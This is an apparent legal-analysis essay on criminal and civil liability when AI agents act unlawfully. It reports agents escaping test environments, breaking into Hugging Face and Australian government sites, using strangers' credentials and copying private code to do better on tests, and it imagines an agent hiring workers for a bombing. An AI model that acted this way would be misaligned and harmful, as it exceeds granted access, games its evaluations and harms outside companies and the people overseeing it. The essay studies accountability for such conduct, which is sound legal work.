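The basic hacking offence, section 1030(a)(2) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and thereby obtains information. The computer must be a "protected computer", which now means almost any machine connected to the internet, including a foreign one if its use affects American commerce. The offence does not require damage, so an intruder who only read statistics on the Medicare portal could be guilty of it. A first offence usually carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the intruder acted for commercial advantage.

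Recklessness appears in (a)(5), which contains three offences about damage, but not in (a)(2). The important difference between the three offences is which fact each mental state applies to.

| Offence | Mental state for the act | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage |
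| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss |

An intruder might break into a hospital's network to read emails and crash a server in the process. If the intruder realised this might happen and carried on, the offence is (a)(5)(B). If the intruder never thought of it, the offence is (a)(5)(C). A person who never meant to enter the network has committed neither offence, however reckless they were in other ways.

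Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could call testing of this kind reckless under (a)(5)(B). Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that prosecutors have statutes they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The theory has a serious weakness, because the evidence about OpenAI tends to show that people noticed a risk of unauthorised access, while the statute requires that they intended the access and were reckless about the damage. If a court did find that OpenAI had intentionally accessed Hugging Face's servers, proving recklessness about the damage might be fairly easy. The prosecutor would still have to show "damage", which the Act defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Running commands on another company's production servers might count, but reading a table of health statistics almost certainly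 would not.

Victims can also sue under section 1030(g). They must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion as loss. In a case Amazon brought, a district court accepted the hours employees had spent blocking unwanted access as evidence of such a loss. A company that had to investigate 17,000 events should therefore easily meet the threshold.

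But a victim can recover only for loss "by reason of a violation" of the criminal provisions, so Hugging Face would have to prove intentional access just as a prosecutor would, though to the lower civil standard. Section 1030(g) also bars claims under it for negligent design or manufacture of software. Hugging Face therefore could not avoid the intent requirement by arguing that OpenAI had been careless in building the model or securing the test environment, although it could still try an ordinary negligence suit under state law. Cohen and colleagues suggest that 1030(g) offers a route to damages on theories of recklessness or foreseeability, which seems optimistic given the intent requirement.

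### Who does the accessing

A court must identify who accessed a computer before it can ask whether the access was intentional. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided who that person is when an AI agent visits a website, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case that did not concern the break-ins. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, Perplexity carried on, and in March a district court ordered it to stop. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order.

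Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, relied on the word "whoever" in the CFAA. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers received pictures of the user's screen and sent instructions back, but that alone did not mean Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and warned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

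In the careless deployment, where a small company gives an agent a lawful job and does not check on it, this reasoning makes the company the likely user and puts the developer further from blame. In the test escape there is no outside user. OpenAI trained the models, ran them on its own systems and set their exercises, so if the agents are tools, only OpenAI could have been using them. Techdirt similarly reads the ruling to mean that a person does the accessing and that the difficulty is working out which person.

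A defence lawyer would read the opinion differently. The Comet user had sent the assistant to Amazon, and the court described an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently". Nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so perhaps no person accessed it. Smith did not settle this, because the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win on the facts before it. The opinion expressly leaves open whether a company might control an agent in a way that means the company itself enters a computer, and it does not address tort claims. The ruling makes it very hard to treat the agent as the offender, but the developer could still be liable.

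Even the reading most favourable to a prosecutor would establish only the act, not the intent. Stockopedia reported that Judge John Hinderaker, a panel member, asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not have to answer because it held that Perplexity had probably not accessed anything.

### Two precedents for liability

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the precedent people raise most often. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread across the early internet and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris had wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anything, but the limit he had set on copying was far too loose. A jury convicted him under the CFAA as it then stood, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction. The court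 held that "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the damage, so it did not matter that Morris had never meant to crash anything.

Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case because the worm did its damage without further direction from its creator. The comparison is sound on this point. Morris did not choose each computer the worm infected, and a developer could not escape liability merely because no engineer had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

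The comparison with Morris fails because he intended unauthorised access. He wrote the worm to get into computers on which he had no account, and was mistaken only about what would happen afterwards. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into computers that belonged to the test, which OpenAI was entitled to let them do, but wrongly expected the agents to stay there. The ruling in his case made it easier to convict someone who had already decided to break into computers without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided to do that.

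*Bowen v. Porsche Cars, N.A., Inc.* (2021) looks closer to the AI agent cases because it involves a company whose software went wrong. Porsche remotely sent a software update to a customer's car, and the customer alleged that it caused damage Porsche did not intend. A federal court in Georgia found that the customer had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. But Porsche, like Morris, meant to reach the computer it reached. The court was also deciding only whether the customer's allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true.

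### Whether repeated incidents amount to knowledge

A more promising argument for liability relies on what companies learned from earlier incidents. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports the view of Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, that only the first organisation could say it had not known its models might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company knows that they might. OpenAI may not be able to use even that excuse, because its own staff had seen forbidden internet access in May.

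The law firm Alston & Bird reaches a compatible view in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), which distinguishes three situations. A user may tell an agent to hack, may give it vague instructions that predictably lead to hacking, or may have no reason to expect what it does. Criminal intent is much harder to prove in the third situation, but there the firm assumes that nothing similar has happened before. It says that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or a failure to respond to repeated signs of trouble could change the analysis. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and had seen several warnings, although it responded to some of them, for example by shutting down the compromised server on 5 July.

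One difficulty in securing a CFAA conviction is that knowing a model can break in is not the same as being practically certain that it will. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of troubling behaviour by agents. With numbers like those, a company that runs enough tests might be practically certain that some agent will break into something. But a car manufacturer is practically certain that somebody will die in one of its cars, and we do not call its directors murderers. Courts would probably require knowledge of something more specific, such as a particular model that keeps escaping from a particular environment.

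The CFAA also requires intentional access, and knowledge is a lesser mental state than intent under the Model Penal Code. This may not prevent a prosecution, because courts have often held that people intend a result they know is practically certain. If a developer ran the July test again with the same model and no better containment, a prosecutor would have a decent argument that the next break-in was intentional. So step 2 gets weaker with each incident, especially for a company that changes nothing.

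Prosecutors might also argue willful blindness. Alston & Bird points to *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), in which the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. OpenAI's conduct on 27 June does not fit this test well. Its responders investigated the alert, found the cause and made what now looks like a bad decision. The argument would be stronger against a company that had stopped reading its agents' records because it did not like what was in them.

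### Reading "employee" for "AI agent"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the week of 28 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, they would "read like a criminal indictment" that included a confession.

This seems right as a description of the conduct. An employee who used strangers' credentials, took administrator control of another company's servers and copied its private code to do better on a test would have committed a crime. The employer might well have committed one too, since federal courts generally hold a corporation responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But as a legal argument, the substitution assumes what the prosecutor has to prove. It supplies a person with a guilty mind when no such person was involved,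 then uses the rules about employees to attribute that mind to the company. The question in step 3 is whether any rule allows this for an AI agent.

Ohm's test also gives different results for different companies, which is a point in its favour. If an Anthropic employee broke into a real company's server after their boss had said that the whole network was a simulation, the employee would have a good defence, because they would not have known that the access was unauthorised. The same goes for the Meta case if its model received similar instructions. A statute that applied to any act that would be a crime for a human would therefore probably reach OpenAI's incident but might miss Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's victims were also hacked.

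### What prosecutors have said

The Justice Department's published charging policy is a considerable obstacle to prosecution. According to Johnson, it requires prosecutors to be able to show that the accused knew, while acting, why the access was not allowed. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the access to Hugging Face until it was over. The department could change the policy without Congress, and the policy does not bind courts, but a judge might well read the statute in much the same way.

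Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was also unsure that amending the statute, as a bill in Congress would do, would help much, because such laws are supposed to apply whatever the technology. Kiran Raj also told Tucker that even if an agent may in some sense intend what it does, he expects that intention to be hard to attribute to the company.

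Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should use its resources against people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then took and changed. Both examples involve misuse, and neither describes a developer whose own model breaks into another company during a test, so his answer is better evidence of the FBI's priorities than of its view of the law. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

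Techdirt describes a general consensus that CFAA charges are unlikely, and gives the lack of serious damage as another reason. It also quotes a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that the department might be keener to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. An attack on critical infrastructure might also make charges more likely. The decision not to charge is therefore partly discretionary. The general limitation period for federal crimes is five years, so a later administration could bring a case over the Hugging Face break-in until July 2031.

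On the published facts, step 2 holds for the mental state that the CFAA requires. If recklessness were enough, step 2 would be doubtful for OpenAI, because some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet against the rules. It would look stronger for Anthropic and Meta, which seem to have believed, carelessly or not, that the environments were sealed. Congress did not make recklessness about access enough for a conviction under the CFAA, and that choice affects the outcome more than whether the agents were autonomous.

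### The British offence

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The maximum sentence is two years.

Two differences would help a British prosecutor. First, the accused only has to make a computer do something with the necessary intent, and does not have to access anything. An engineer who starts a test has made a computer do something, so the question the Ninth Circuit considered hardly arises. Second, under section 1 the intent does not have to be directed at any particular computer, program or data. An engineer who wanted the agents to break into someone's servers could not object that they had not meant Hugging Face's.

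The prosecution would still fail on the mental state, and more clearly than in the United States, because the Act expressly requires the defendant to know that the intended access is unauthorised. OpenAI's engineers intended access to the test's own targets, which was authorised. Staff at the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, but unless they meant it to attack the software project, they did not intend unauthorised access either.

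Section 3 of the Act, like (a)(5)(B), covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that the act that caused the impairment is unauthorised. American law therefore shares the potential gap that Mishcon de Reya sees in the Act, over people who negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system.

### Suits and inquiries

The first suit to test these questions against OpenAI uses California law, whose wording is more favourable to the claimant. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued the company in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on section 502 of the state's Penal Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. "Knowingly" is easier to prove than "intentionally", and a company that starts an agent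 can cause access without accessing the computer itself.

According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid such conduct in future. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

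The suit also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This may answer the objection that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. But the claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including that the company acted knowingly. OpenAI can still argue that nobody knew of the access, because that defence does not depend on the AI's autonomy.

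The Ninth Circuit's ruling is another problem for LASST. Judge Smith considered the same section of the Penal Code and concluded that Amazon's state claim would "rise and fall together" with its federal one, because both depend on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. But a California court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, and Perplexity, unlike OpenAI, could point to a user. LASST may also have trouble showing that it suffered a loss of its own, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

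Alston & Bird found no criminal cases under the CFAA over autonomous hacking by an AI agent as of 30 July, and the FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has opened an inquiry into the break-ins. In Australia, New South Wales agencies began investigating the fire statistics case, and OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee on AI in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about the delay. The government learned of the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), and OpenAI has accepted that it should have told officials sooner.

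## Whether criminal law can supply the missing wrongdoer

A prosecutor who cannot prove the intent required by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can still turn to the general rules of criminal law. Some of these rules make one person guilty of an act that someone else carried out, but step 3 of the argument is that none of them makes a person guilty of what an AI system does. Criminal law also punishes people for their own carelessness, and a case based on carelessness might not need any of those rules.

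### Innocent agents

An adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs is guilty of the crime, and the child is not. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a criminal act but lacks the capacity or the knowledge to be guilty of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives an old English example. Saunders, meaning to kill only his wife, gave her a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, and his wife was not guilty of any crime.

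The federal version is section 2(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". This wording suits AI agents well because it does not specify who or what must perform the act, and requires only that the act would be a crime if a person performed it. The fraudster in the directed scam therefore has no defence in the fact that only the agent communicated with the victim.

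The word "willfully" is the obstacle, because Abbott and Sarch explain that innocent agency requires intent, or at least knowledge, that the agent will bring about the prohibited result. In the test escape, where a model under test attacks an outside company unasked, the engineers caused the break-in in the sense that it would not have happened without them, but they wanted the model to attack only the computers in the test. They would be in a much worse position if they ran the same test again after a break-in, as they would be under the CFAA.

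The rule gives similar results for the ownerless system, which runs where nobody controls it and steals to pay for its computing. If somebody released the model so that it would steal, that person wilfully caused the thefts, and the only difficulty is finding the person. If the model copied itself onto the computers, nobody wilfully caused the thefts.

A related rule extends guilt to crimes that the defendant did not plan. Someone who deliberately helps with a theft may also be guilty of a murder that an accomplice commits during it, if the murder was reasonably foreseeable. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, has suggested applying this rule to AI, but Abbott and Sarch object that it generally applies only to someone who already intended another crime. Testing a model is not a crime, so someone who intends only to test one does not meet that condition.

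The nearest real case involved a 2014 artwork, the Random Darknet Shopper. A group of artists gave this program $100 in bitcoin a week to make random purchases on an illicit online market. It bought ecstasy pills, among other things, and these were shown in a Swiss gallery. The police seized the program and its purchases, but the prosecutor dropped the case because the exhibition raised questions of public interest.

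Lagioia and Sartor, in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, vary the facts of this case to test who would be guilty. If the artists had wanted drugs, the program would be an innocent agent and the artists would be guilty. If they had taken an unreasonable risk by letting it shop in a market full of drugs, they would be guilty only if the drug offence covered recklessness or negligence. If they had done neither, nobody would be guilty, although somebody might owe compensation. American drug law generally requires a person to act "knowingly or intentionally", so artists who had only been careless would have a good defence there, at least until they opened the parcel and knew they had drugs.

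### When an AI agent hires people

Krook's hardest cases involve people who contribute to the harm without being guilty of a crime. AI agents can now hire people through online labour platforms, and one site, RentAHuman, exists for that purpose. An agent planning a bombing could pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, another to rent storage space, another to find out where a major sporting event is taking place, and another to buy tickets to it. Each job is lawful, and a worker who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect a bombing.

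These workers are innocent agents, like Saunders's wife. If a human user asked for the bombing, the law holds the user guilty, not the workers or the software. But Krook also describes a user who gives an agent only the lawful goal of making money and returns to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with a registered company, hired staff and weekly meetings. A court would find that only the AI agent had a criminal plan, and the agent is not a person.

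A worker who knew the plan could be guilty, but perhaps not of every offence that a human gang would commit. Conspiracy requires an agreement, which in federal law must be between at least two guilty people, so someone who knowingly accepts a job from a criminal AI agent has probably not conspired with anybody. In English law, a person is guilty of assisting a crime only if they know the essential facts that make it a crime. Krook thinks a worker who deliberately avoids asking questions might meet that standard. The police would also have an incentive to pursue the workers if they could not identify anyone else.

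Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 combinations and no liability in nine. The count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself. Krook also finds the developer not liable for the pyramid scheme on the ground that it did not foresee what the agent would do, but this reasoning was easier to accept before the 2026 break-ins.

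### A company and its employees

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* traces the rule that makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). The railroad had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers, and the Supreme Court held that it was answerable for its employees' crimes because a corporation can act only through its agents.

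Just Security expects criminal liability of this kind to become increasingly likely as companies hand more decisions to AI agents. Liability would depend on whether the AI system acted within the scope of its "employment" and meant to benefit the company. In the test escape, the case for scope is fairly strong, because the model was working on the exercises it had been given, and a company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. Intent to benefit the company is less clear, since a model that cheats makes the test less useful to the company running it.

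The more basic obstacle is that no person has committed a crime for which the company could be held responsible. Paul Ohm's suggestion of reading "AI agent" as "OpenAI employee" faces the same problem. The statute in the railroad case covered the acts of any "officer, agent, or other person" working for the railroad, and software is none of these. Mukherjee and Chang point out that AI is legally property, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying it personhood.

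The *Model Penal Code* has a narrower rule for ordinary crimes. A company is guilty if its board or a senior manager authorised the offence or "recklessly tolerated" it. This rule would not make a company guilty of the model's break-in, even if executives saw warnings and let the test go on, because the break-in is not an offence.

British law is more protective of companies. Krook explains that it usually attributes to a company only the mental states of those who represent its "controlling mind and will", in practice a few directors and senior managers. A junior employee who hacked a rival without senior staff knowing would not usually make the company guilty, so Ohm's substitution would often fail to establish guilt in Britain even if a court accepted it.

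A prosecutor might instead add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. The First Circuit upheld the conviction, although it also looked for evidence that the bank had broken the law wilfully, which could include flagrant indifference to its duties. The D.C. Circuit rejected the theory of combined knowledge in 2010, in a civil case about false claims for government money.

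Collective knowledge would help a prosecutor show what OpenAI knew about the risk, because the company as a whole may have known more than any one of the people who saw the warnings of May and June. But no employee seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, so combining employees' knowledge would not show that the company knew. A prosecutor would have to argue that a company knows whatever its software has recorded, which would mean that every company knows everything in its own logs, even if no one has read them.

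Australian law offers a more promising route. In 2024 the High Court of Australia ruled on a civil case about a college that had removed checks protecting students from unsuitable enrolments. Krook quotes the court's view that when senior people have authorised a system, the acts of "automated processes" within it can be the company's own. Krook suggests a developer with poor safety practices could have a reckless state of mind under this approach, but says applying the approach to AI agents would require changes to the law.

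### Recklessness and negligence

A prosecutor can avoid having to attribute an AI system's actions to a person by charging people with what they did themselves, such as running a dangerous test badly. The AI system is then the means by which they caused harm, like a boiler that explodes because nobody maintained it. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and causing one by criminal negligence is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

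The 2026 break-ins caused no reported injuries, so these offences do not obviously apply to them. Suppose, however, that the model in the test escape had broken into a hospital's network while looking for answers and disabled the software that controls the drug pumps, and that a patient had died. To convict the head of testing of manslaughter, a prosecutor would have the difficult task of proving both that the decision to run the test caused the death and that the head of testing was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that somebody would die.

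The defence would argue that the model's decision to attack the hospital broke the chain of causation between the test and the death. A free and deliberate act by another human being often does this, but an AI system's act is less likely to, because the system is not legally a person. Its lack of legal personhood therefore prevents a prosecutor from charging the model but makes it easier to charge the people who ran it. The gap in time and space between a programmer's work and an injury is still a problem. Bo notes this gap in *Are Programmers in or out of Control* and proposes asking whether the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and whether guarding against it was part of the job.

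The head of testing would not need to have foreseen this hospital or this patient. Under the Code, it does not matter that a different person was hurt or that the harm came about in an unexpected way, provided the harm was of the same kind the defendant foresaw and was not too remote or accidental. Worrying that the model might steal another company's code would therefore not be enough when the harm was a death, and neither would a vague sense that something could go wrong.

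In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) doubts that negligence can make anyone criminally liable when a system's ability to learn makes the harm unpredictable for everyone involved. Abbott and Sarch give an example in which two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car. The two pieces of code interact in a way that neither could have expected, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts. Neither programmer is guilty of anything. Sachoulidou makes an exception for a person who has real control over a system and is legally required to monitor it and interrupt it when it becomes dangerous.

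Sachoulidou also discusses the doctrine of permissible risk, under which the law tolerates the danger that remains when people have taken proper care, as it does with cars and nuclear power. A developer could use this doctrine as a defence, but the defence is weaker after an escape because the tolerance depends on effective precautions.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving technology killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but was allegedly streaming a television programme on a phone. Bo reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, blamed failings by both the driver and Uber. The car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but its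 software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

In March 2019 prosecutors announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Just Security says the decision not to charge Uber shows how hard it is to hold the makers of autonomous technology criminally responsible unless the harm was clearly foreseeable or they disregarded known risks. Uber did have some warning, however. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2018 that a manager in Uber's testing operation had emailed executives a few days before the crash to complain about how often the cars were being damaged.

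The case is only weak evidence of what the law allows, because prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and no court considered its conduct. It is better evidence of whom prosecutors choose to charge. Vasquez was the person closest to the death, and it was easy to understand what a driver watching television had done wrong. In the fatal version of the test escape, her nearest equivalent might be an on-call employee who saw an alert and advised against stopping the test. That employee would probably have had much less influence over the danger than whoever designed the test or decided to switch off the safeguards.

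Prosecutors sometimes charge companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people, arguing that executives knew about a design flaw and left it alone to save money. A jury acquitted Ford in 1980, but in 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire. The maximum fine was about $3.5 million, which would hardly deter a company of that size.

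Just Security's clearest example of recklessness that led to a conviction is *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building, and they killed a neighbour in the hallway. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. Knoller had received repeated warnings and admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold the dogs, yet she walked them without muzzles. The California Supreme Court held that she could be convicted of murder only if she had been aware that she was endangering someone's life, and a trial judge later reinstated the jury's murder verdict.

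According to Just Security, the equivalent for a developer would be repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent serious harm, followed by a choice not to adopt a feasible safeguard. It rates the present risk of such a prosecution as "likely low". OpenAI's warnings before the July break-in concerned network access, and nobody had been injured. A second fatal escape from the same company would be a very different case, because the first would have served as a warning.

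The Justice Department has also played down the risk of prosecution for developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its criminal division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Galeotti was mainly reassuring developers whose tools other people misuse, and his statement does not settle whether a developer could be prosecuted when its own test goes wrong. In any case, state prosecutors, whom the department does not control, handle most manslaughter and endangerment cases.

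### Offences that need no guilty mind

Strict-liability offences could in principle make a developer guilty without proof of what its staff knew. They can also make executives personally guilty. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. He was fined $250 after inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park had asked his staff to deal with the problem, but the rats were still there at the next inspection.

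Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer rule. An executive is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless they were powerless to do it. The head of an AI company would easily fit this description. If they had delegated containing a dangerous model to a team that failed, they would be in much the same position as Park.

But the rule only adds a defendant to an offence that already exists. Park was guilty because federal food law makes it a crime to hold food in conditions where it may become contaminated, regardless of intent. No comparable federal law makes it a crime for a company's model to get out of its test environment, and California enforces SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, with civil penalties. The rule also doesn't help with the ownerless system, which has no company and therefore no officer.

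A prosecutor could ask a court to read an existing crime as one of strict liability, but federal courts resist this. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically and said he did not know it could. The statute did not mention a mental state, but the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew what the gun could do, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), about threats posted on Facebook, the Court held that negligence was not enough to convict under another statute that specified no mental state. A judge who followed these cases would be very unlikely to convict an engineer of a serious crime for something a model did without anyone's knowledge.

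Feiler (2023) proposes in *The Artificially Intelligent Trolley Problem* that American criminal law hold the creators, owners and users of AI strictly liable, with immunity for those who meet set standards. This would require new legislation, which is some evidence that current law does not go that far.

### Prosecuting the AI system

If no human is guilty, a court might convict the machine. Hallevy argues that an AI system that meets every element of an offence, including the mental ones, should be criminally liable like anyone else. He relies on a comparison with corporations, which are not human and cannot go to prison but are regularly convicted.

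Lagioia and Sartor imagine a medical robot that gives a patient a drug without knowing of an allergy, and another that gives a drug it knows will be fatal, to save money on treatment. Both patients die, but only the second death looks like a killing. Lagioia and Sartor think AI systems can have something close enough to beliefs and intentions for the law to distinguish these cases. They think whether to punish the system should depend on whether doing so would deter harm.

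Abbott and Sarch examine the strongest case for punishing AI, which they call "Hard AI Crime", meaning conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, but that cannot practically be traced to a person or for which no identifiable person is guilty. They find that punishing the system could be coherent in theory. A legislature could attribute a human's mental state to it, as the law does with companies, or create strict-liability offences for AI. They answer the objection that software cannot suffer by arguing that punishment need only be something people normally consider unpleasant, and that a court could in any case convict a system without punishing it.

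They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it would require radical changes to the law, might harm innocent owners, and could create pressure to give AI systems rights. They prefer modest changes to the crimes that apply to people, and wider civil liability. In 2019 they also argued against major reforms on the ground that there was no sign that Hard AI Crime was common. The 2026 incidents weaken that point, although most of them involve a company that prosecutors can identify.

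Krook's objections are more practical. If a court punishes one running copy of a model, the user can open a new chat and start again. If it punishes the whole model, it also shuts down millions of copies that caused no harm. Some systems can copy themselves elsewhere before anyone punishes them. A conviction also seems to add little. In the ownerless system, where there may be nobody else to charge, the useful step is to seize or wipe the computers, which a court can authorise without finding the software guilty.

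Convicting an AI system might still satisfy victims. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) discusses the public's desire to punish AI and a possible "satisfaction gap" if the law ignores that desire. But a ceremonial conviction could also satisfy people too easily, and a careless developer would benefit if the public blamed the model.

### Harm short of injury

Recklessness has a much smaller role when the harm is to data or money. Abbott and Sarch point to a few offences in the Model Penal Code that could serve as examples for new laws, such as risking catastrophe and criminal mischief. Criminal mischief covers some reckless interference with tangible property, so it would not cover copying a company's private code. It also covers recklessly causing financial loss by deception. In a state that has adopted this part of the Code, it could apply to the food bank director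 whose agent invented a generous businessman, but only if the director had noticed the risk that the agent would lie. There is no general offence of recklessly letting an AI system do something that would be a crime for a person.

Step 3 therefore holds only in part. The existing rules attribute an AI system's act to a person who wanted it or knew that it would happen, and no American court has gone further in a criminal case. But a prosecutor does not need to attribute the act to anyone to charge a developer that ignored clear warnings of death or serious injury. If the July test had killed a patient, the main obstacle would have been proving what the staff expected. Because the agents took code and credentials instead, a prosecutor would have to rely on the CFAA and prove intentional access.

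## Civil liability and its need for an injured claimant

A company that sues for negligence does not have to prove that anybody meant harm or even noticed the danger. Civil law is therefore the strongest reply to the claim that existing law does not cover loss of control, and the Trump administration relies on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also reports a warning from law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

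Weil's warning holds for a developer that took reasonable care and still lost control of its model, but it is too strong when the developer was careless and the victim is identifiable. Hugging Face's position after the July break-in shows what an ordinary lawsuit could achieve.

### A negligence suit by Hugging Face

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the break-in, and that the break-in caused a loss. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, thinks negligence fits the facts better than the federal hacking law (the CFAA), because OpenAI chose to disable its safety classifiers and run models with offensive hacking skills in an environment that failed to contain them.

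People generally owe a duty of care to strangers whom they might foreseeably injure, or whose property they might damage, but American courts are reluctant to extend that duty to purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from an underground gas storage site drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local shops sued for lost business. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed the shops no duty, because the leak had not damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that its agents likewise damaged no property and only took up Hugging Face's staff time. Hugging Face probably has the better argument, because the agents attacked it directly and took control of its systems, whereas the court was worried about an endless line of claims from businesses that had each lost a few customers.

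To decide whether there was a breach, many courts use a comparison that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose closer monitoring of the July test would have cost $200,000 and prevented a 10% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so skipping the monitoring was careless.

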